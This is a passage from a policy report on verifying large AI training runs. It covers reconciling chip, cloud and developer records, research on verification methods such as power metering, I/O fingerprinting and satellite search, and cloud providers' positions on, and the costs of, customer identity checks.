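Better records would remove many of these errors, but a worldwide reconciliation would still need to be very precise. If 1 million H100-equivalents are 5% of the world's total, that total is about 20 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, uses about 3,200 of them over 90 days, or 0.016%. A run of 10²⁷ operations over the same period uses 1.6%, which is a more realistic target. Reconciliation is therefore better suited to finding very large runs, or to checking one company or country closely, than to finding every run above the EU's threshold.

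Comparing two independent records can reveal signs of chip smuggling, even with public data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a gap this large is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

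Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and only six months of government records to find a pattern of chip diversion. This evidence gives investigators good reason to look for the missing chips, though it doesn't show where every one of them is.

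### When three checks are better than one

Suppose chip records miss 30% of hidden training runs, cloud records miss 40%, and developers' reports miss 50%. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss the same run is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%.

Now suppose the cloud provider merely copies the developer's statement. Its report adds nothing, and the chance rises to

0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

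The regulator receives three reports in both cases, and could easily believe that it has three checks when it really has two.

A cloud provider that can't tell training from inference may ask the customer and copy the answer into its records without any dishonest intent. A good forgery of an ownership document could fool both the chip exporter and the cloud provider. If 10% of hidden projects had a forgery that fooled everyone, more checks of the same document could never bring the miss rate below 10%.

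Reports reinforce each other when they come from different people and machines, as customs entries, a provider's billing records and a developer's training logs do. The tax evidence suggests that such reports also deter lying better, because a developer can't be sure what the other reports contain.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three checks independently flags 5% of honest customers, at least one will flag about 14% of them. Acting only when at least two checks flag a customer would reduce this to about 0.7%, but the regulator would miss 35% of the hidden runs instead of 6%. It would make sense for the regulator to ask questions after one flag and send inspectors after two.

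These calculations apply only when the checks cover the same way of cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose three checks together catch 94% of secret training runs in known data centers, but the only search for hidden data centers finds half of them. A developer that can build a hidden one then has a 50% chance of escaping detection, and a fourth check on known data centers would not lower that chance.

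### Research on verification

Shavit (2023) set out an early design for such a system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would use a directory of chip owners to locate and visit a random sample of chips, then check that the saved fingerprints matched the developer's record.

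The number of chips inspectors must examine depends heavily on the size of the run they are trying to catch. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run twice as large as the limit. They would need to examine only 60 if the limit were slightly above 10²⁶, but 24,300 if it were 3 × 10²³, roughly what GPT-3 took to train.

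Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide at the 10²⁵ level. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the design needed a secure way to prove that a training record was genuine, and none existed. Researchers had already found ways to defeat earlier versions. Many chips already in use also lacked the security features the design needed.

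Baker and colleagues wanted a system that would not depend on a single technology. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared uses are true, checking that they follow the rules, looking for undeclared uses in known data centers, and looking for hidden data centers. They then describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- security features inside the chips;
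- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues' proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect that cheats could get around its first three layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Chip security has a mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. The last three layers could start soon because they need little new technology, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

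*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter for a whole facility could distinguish training from inference. In simulations, the paper's method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The one disguise that worked hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing. If this holds in real data centers, a meter could help explain the 4,000 chips without revealing the operator's code.

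*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data center. An auditor could later pick some of the fingerprints and have a secure facility check whether the operator's account of its work explained the underlying data. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the data center, but wouldn't directly prevent the training. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

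| Method | How far it has come |
|---|---|
| Comparing trade and sales records | In use with public data, with large errors |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Established in other fields, but their effect on AI is unclear |
| Confidential safety tests on secure chips | The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot |
| Detecting training from power use | Tested in simulation |
| Proving that a training record is genuine | Partial methods, some of which researchers have fooled |
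| Recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data center | Designed |
| Tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work | Designed, with major unsolved problems |

The methods that would reveal the most about a training run are generally the least ready for use. So for the next few years, a regulator would have to rely mainly on business records, inspections and people willing to disclose what they know.

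Hidden data centers may remain the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites with at least about 10,000 H100s. One image-recognition program it cites found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

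The example's 6,000 missing chips could therefore all be in one building that satellites would overlook. If the owner actively hid the site, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. According to them, public sources link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data to a specific owner. They expect further work to trace many of the others but still leave about a million unaccounted for. Better sales records would help more than better satellites, at least for chips that companies haven't sold yet.

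### Repeating the same work

A company that rents chips and also uses Claude for security work may have to prove its identity to a reseller, the data center and Anthropic. The chip exporter may also investigate the company under the November 2026 rule. All four could buy the same report on the company's owners. These repeated checks cost money and delay honest customers, but add little protection if all four rely on the same company registry.

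They could also reach different conclusions from the same facts. A Chinese investor's 30% stake, for example, would matter under the 2024 US proposal but probably not under Anthropic's terms or the November rule. Chip counts could differ by thousands without anyone doing anything wrong if one company counts chips when it pays for them and another when it switches them on.

Each additional copy of the data raises the chance of a leak. If five organizations hold a developer's computing records and each has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is almost 10%. A competitor could use those records to learn, for example, when the developer started training its next model.

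Matching records by company name also produces mistakes. A group of 1,000 large customers contains about 500,000 possible pairs, so a program that wrongly matched one pair in 10,000 would produce about 50 false matches. If ten companies really had split an order with a hidden partner, most of the program's warnings would be wrong.

Each party may also check less carefully because it assumes another has done the work. Suppose one careful provider would miss 10% of disguised customers. If an exporter checked just as carefully and independently, the two together would miss only 1%. But if each relaxed because the other was also checking, and so missed 40%, together they would miss 16%, more than the careful provider would miss alone.

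### Shared identifiers and one receiving agency

Most false matches would disappear if every report used the same code for a company, as banks already do with the international Legal Entity Identifier. Data centers, chips and large training runs could have codes too. A reseller would then report the code of the cluster it rents, so the regulator would count the chips only once, no matter how many companies had sublet them. Reports should also describe the same date and use the same definitions of ownership and capacity.

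One agency should receive the reports. In the US, the Commerce Department is the obvious candidate because it already handles chip exports, and the main AI bills before Congress would put their new regulator there. It would need an agreement with the European Commission to see notifications from developers. A single agency would be a tempting target for spies, so it should collect totals rather than code or model weights, and limit the number of staff who can link a company's name to its computing.

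Companies could share the routine part of an identity check. The first company to verify a customer could issue a certificate, which others could accept unless they saw contrary evidence. But one successful forgery would then fool every company that accepted the certificate. For an order of thousands of chips, a second check using different sources is worth the extra cost.

Providers and developers should measure separately even when identity checks are shared. If they report without seeing each other's figures, the agency will have two independent numbers to compare.

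The law also needs to assign each duty to a specific party. It could make the company that signs the contract with the customer responsible for identifying the customer's parent company, even if an exporter has already checked. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a failure to report as a possible sign of complicity. If inspectors used chip records to find a large customer that a provider had never reported, the provider would have to explain the omission, and assuming that someone else had checked would not be a sufficient excuse.

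## Which companies support cloud customer checks, and who bears the cost

If a law makes cloud providers identify their customers, the providers have to pay for the checks and may lose customers who don't want to be checked. Some large providers have supported the idea in principle anyway, but they have seldom supported the specific duties that governments proposed.

### Microsoft's proposal of 2023

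Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* proposed that governments license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centers those developers use. To get a license, a data center operator would need good cybersecurity and physical security, and might have to show that it followed export controls. Developers would have to "know the cloud", meaning they could use only licensed data centers. They could run their own if they met the same standards.

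In some sensitive cases, the operator would have to know who was using the model. It might also have to tell a regulator when a customer's computing looked like a large training run.

Microsoft was tentative about several of these duties. It called the reports on training runs "one possible approach" and left open who should collect and keep customer data. It discussed knowing the customer mostly in terms of people who use a finished model, not companies that rent chips to train one. The paper is good evidence that Microsoft wanted data centers to have a role in oversight, but not that it would have accepted everything Egan and Heim proposed later that year.

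### Comments on the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department received 522 comments on its 2024 proposal to make US cloud companies verify foreign customers of any size. Some wanted the department to drop the disclosure requirements and others wanted it to narrow them, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department that the proposed rule would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign providers or to their own less secure machines (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft wanted targeted checks and asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024).

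Microsoft's position is more consistent than it may seem. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* reports that Microsoft and Google had already opposed the order behind the identity checks, apparently in a 2021 consultation. In 2023 Microsoft supported oversight of very powerful AI, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server.

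The 2024 evidence for Google and Oracle comes from trade associations, whose members may not agree with everything they file. Google appears to belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), since CCIA (2024) cited an award to Google's cloud as an example of its members' security record. CCIA and ten other associations predicted in a joint letter (CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, 2024) that identity checks would "do little" for national security because hackers would lie about who they were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which signed the letter, made the same argument in its own comments.

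The eleven associations preferred to exempt providers from customer checks if they look for suspicious behavior. Looking for suspicious behavior may well be the better way to catch hackers, who have to do something unusual to attack a network. It would be less useful for AI, because a training run for a company with a parent in Shenzhen looks much like any other. The associations also suggested limiting the reports on AI training to customers from countries of concern, which would leave out an unknown startup in an allied country.

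Microsoft and Oracle both belong to BSA, a software trade association. BSA (2024) wrote that customer checks can play an important role in AI oversight if they concentrate on the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But it wanted to remove or weaken most of the particular duties:

| The 2024 proposal | BSA's request |
|---|---|
| Verify customers before opening an account | Let them start while the provider verifies them |
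| Keep records for two years after an account closes | Keep them for at most 90 days |
| Report foreign customers' large training runs | Have the customers report, and check that they have done so |
| Certify the identity program every year | Update the department only after a significant change |
| Drop foreign resellers that don't make a good-faith effort | Remove this duty |
| Fines, and up to 20 years in prison | Civil penalties only |

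Some of these requests are reasonable for small accounts but risky for large ones. A customer that used 10,000 H100s for 30 days before the provider verified it could perform about 10²⁵ operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold. If a model caused harm six months after its developer closed the account, the provider might already have deleted the records investigators needed.

BSA's idea of having customers report their own training runs is more promising, and Heim and colleagues propose something similar. But the regulator would have only the developer's figure for the amount of computing, and none from the provider to check it against.

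### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Companies can still file formal comments on the November 2026 remote-access rule, so the early evidence is mostly about what they have done.

Companies that sell Nvidia chips have told neoclouds that they won't supply them if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Nvidia itself had previously refused to sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

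Nvidia's limit would allow a neocloud with 10,000 H100s to rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies. The new rule allows about 760 without a license, and the government might grant a license for more, but the sellers' condition allows none.

The sellers' caution is understandable, because a seller that misjudges a neocloud's customers could face penalties but loses little when a Chinese university can't rent eight chips. But if the condition spreads, it will exclude the small users Egan and Heim wanted to keep on US-controlled chips.

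Some data center operators are already losing business. Since the rule took effect, sellers have put thousands of Nvidia B300s on the market, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers are looking for US customers instead, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month, Stan reports. The rule was in force for only a week of that month, so it probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Alibaba, which rents out computing and develops AI, warned that the rule could affect some of its data center expansion abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

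The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic on cloud checks are less clear. Interconnected, a technology blog, said in 2023 that Microsoft and OpenAI had pushed the idea, but cited no document from OpenAI. OpenAI was better known that year for supporting the licensing of developers. Anthropic verifies some of its own customers and bars companies with majority Chinese ownership, but this doesn't show whether it wants Amazon or Google to collect more information about Anthropic.

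### What companies stand to gain

Companies seldom explain how a rule would help them commercially, so their motives are mostly a matter of inference.

Large cloud companies have some reason to support customer checks. Interconnected points out that they already serve banks and comply with banks' strict requirements. They would therefore have less to build than a new GPU cloud. They could even profit from a rule that cost their small competitors more.

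But if that were their main consideration, Amazon should have welcomed the 2024 proposal. The proposal applied only to US providers and their resellers, so Amazon may have worried more about foreign competitors than about small US ones. The large cloud providers' positions fit the explanation that they will accept checks on a few large customers but don't want to inconvenience millions of small ones.

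A cloud company might also support a light duty to check customers because it hopes to avoid stricter rules, such as limits on chips or licenses for developers. A company that builds data centers abroad has an interest in convincing the US government that it can control who uses them. The hope of avoiding stricter rules doesn't explain Microsoft's 2023 paper well, though, because the paper proposed licensing for developers as well as data centers.

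Chipmakers may prefer to leave the checks to their customers. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software, so the neoclouds do some of the checking and Nvidia can keep selling to them. It's hard to tell whether Nvidia is mainly protecting its sales or trying to stop smuggling, since the software could do both.

AI developers probably want cloud providers to hold as little information about them as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies that also compete with them, so more detailed reports could reveal their plans to rivals. But developers may prefer a cloud check that covers only identity and chip-hours to a rule requiring them to disclose their training methods.

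### The cost of checking customers

If customer checks cost every provider $5 million a year, a provider with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.005% of it on checks, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. If the smaller provider's profit was 10% of its revenue before the checks, they would cut that profit in half.

The smaller provider couldn't easily pass the cost on to its customers, because it would have to raise its prices by about 5% while the larger one would hardly have to raise them at all. The smaller provider's owners would therefore bear most of the cost. If all providers faced similar costs relative to their revenue, they would probably pass more of them on to customers.

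The $5 million figure is an assumption, and the available estimates vary widely. The Department of Commerce (2024) put the cost of its proposal at up to $172 million a year for 1,837 companies, or about $93,000 each. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program. For a provider with $100 million in annual revenue, the Commerce estimate is about 0.1% of revenue each year, while the coalition member's estimate is a one-time cost of more than 1%.

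Much of the disagreement is about the cost of checking one customer. The department assumed a manager could do it in 20 minutes, for $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each review. That survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and benefits if people think compliance is expensive. But 20 minutes is clearly not enough time to trace the owners of a shell company.

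The number of customers matters as much as the cost of each check. Reviewing 1,000 customers would cost $39,000 at the department's figure but up to $4.5 million at the banks' figure. If the provider had to investigate only its 50 largest customers, it would spend at most $225,000 at the banks' figure, or about 0.2% of a small provider's revenue.

Requiring checks only for customers above a high threshold is therefore a better way to help small providers than exempting them, because an exemption would show dishonest customers where they could rent without being checked. The 2024 proposal also offered a way to save money by letting a provider adopt another's program. If 20 small clouds split the cost of a $5 million verification service equally, each would pay $250,000.

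Ownership checks would probably require the most new work. According to the coalition, providers rarely if ever ask who owns their business customers, and many customers consider this information commercially sensitive. Dropping these checks would save money but make shell companies much harder to detect.

### Privacy

The 2024 proposal would have affected the privacy of far more people than AI oversight requires. Providers would have had to check Americans too in order to find out which customers were foreign. The coalition worried about people under repressive governments who rely on anonymous internet services, and about criminals stealing identities to pass the checks. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also warned of a threat to free speech online.

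These objections are strong against checks on everyone who rents a server, but much weaker against checks on customers who rent 1,000 H100s, who are almost certainly companies spending millions of dollars. The provider would still have to protect the home addresses and identity documents of the companies' owners, but for perhaps a few hundred people instead of millions.

A more serious difficulty is the Stored Communications Act, a US law that generally stops cloud companies from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA argued that the 2024 duty to report training runs would violate this law by requiring names, payment details and information about the training without any such order.

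Having customers report their own training runs, as BSA suggested, would avoid much of the conflict. The act also allows some disclosures with the customer's consent, so a provider might make consent a condition of renting thousands of chips. But a court might not accept consent that the government had effectively required. A safer option would be for Congress to authorize a narrow report of the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use.

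### Foreign customers and national clouds

US providers can also lose business abroad because of a US rule. Under the 2024 proposal, a German company could have avoided the checks by renting from a German cloud. The eleven associations that signed the joint letter, including German and Japanese industry groups, warned that foreign customers might suspect US providers of collecting personal data for US law enforcement, and that this could strain the agreement under which companies transfer data from the EU to the US.

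Such suspicions give governments a reason to build national clouds. If a French ministry thinks Washington can demand information about its computing from Microsoft, it may choose a French provider even if the service is worse. BSA suggested exempting lower-risk governments, which would be an easy concession because the US has little need to verify a French ministry's identity.

The objection is weaker for very large AI orders, because few providers anywhere can supply 32,000 connected chips. The November 2026 rule also applies to foreign data centers that use US-controlled chips, so a customer can't escape it just by leaving a US cloud. This protects US cloud companies but moves some of the risk to US chipmakers, because foreign buyers now have another reason to want chips the US doesn't control. China has also threatened countermeasures.

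An international system could reduce these losses. BSA proposed that developers report their computing use to their own governments, which would then share the information. A German developer might accept this more readily than reporting to Washington. Someone would still have to check the developers' figures, and countries would have to agree on what to share.

### Providers that also build AI

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also rent computing to other developers. Customer checks could give them information about a competitor's owners, funding and plans. The three companies would also have to decide whether to delay or refuse that competitor's orders, and they may own part of another developer that would benefit. Interconnected supports customer checks but warns that they could strengthen the large cloud providers by leaving less room for new ones.

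Large cloud providers already know how much computing their customers use, so a basic check would probably add little to their power. The danger is greater if they also collect developers' training plans or safety results. A developer could send those directly to the regulator and give the provider only a receipt. The law could also bar the provider's compliance staff from sharing customer information with its AI teams.

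Customers need more protection against refusals. A provider should be able to ask for missing documents, but it could abuse the power to reject a competitor's order as suspicious. It would be better if a government agency made the final decision on large orders and customers could appeal. The agency would need to decide quickly, because a delay of several months could hurt a startup almost as much as a refusal.

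Microsoft's 2023 plan assumed that developers could choose among several licensed data centers. That choice would help a developer that distrusted one provider, but only if smaller clouds could afford the license.

### The advantage for US companies

The November 2026 rule favors companies headquartered in the US, which don't need the license that a Malaysian company needs to receive advanced chips in Malaysia. The exemption requires reports, but the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips is responsible for them, according to Morrison Foerster.

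The advantage could be much larger than the cost of customer checks. Suppose a license takes 90 days and delays the opening of a data center with 10,000 H100s. At $2.65 per chip per hour, the operator would lose about $57 million in rent, more than 11 times the $5 million assumed for annual compliance. A US competitor could open on time and sign up the same customers.

The US government should treat a cloud company in Seattle somewhat differently from one in Johor, Malaysia, because it can supervise the Seattle company more easily and punish that company's managers if they lie. But a US headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty, as the charges against a co-founder of Super Micro suggest, and an honest Malaysian operator can't quickly become a US company.

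A fairer rule would let foreign operators earn the same exemption by accepting inspections and reporting their large customers, roughly as the validated end user program of 2024 did. Operators would still pay for the inspections and reports but would avoid most of the delay.
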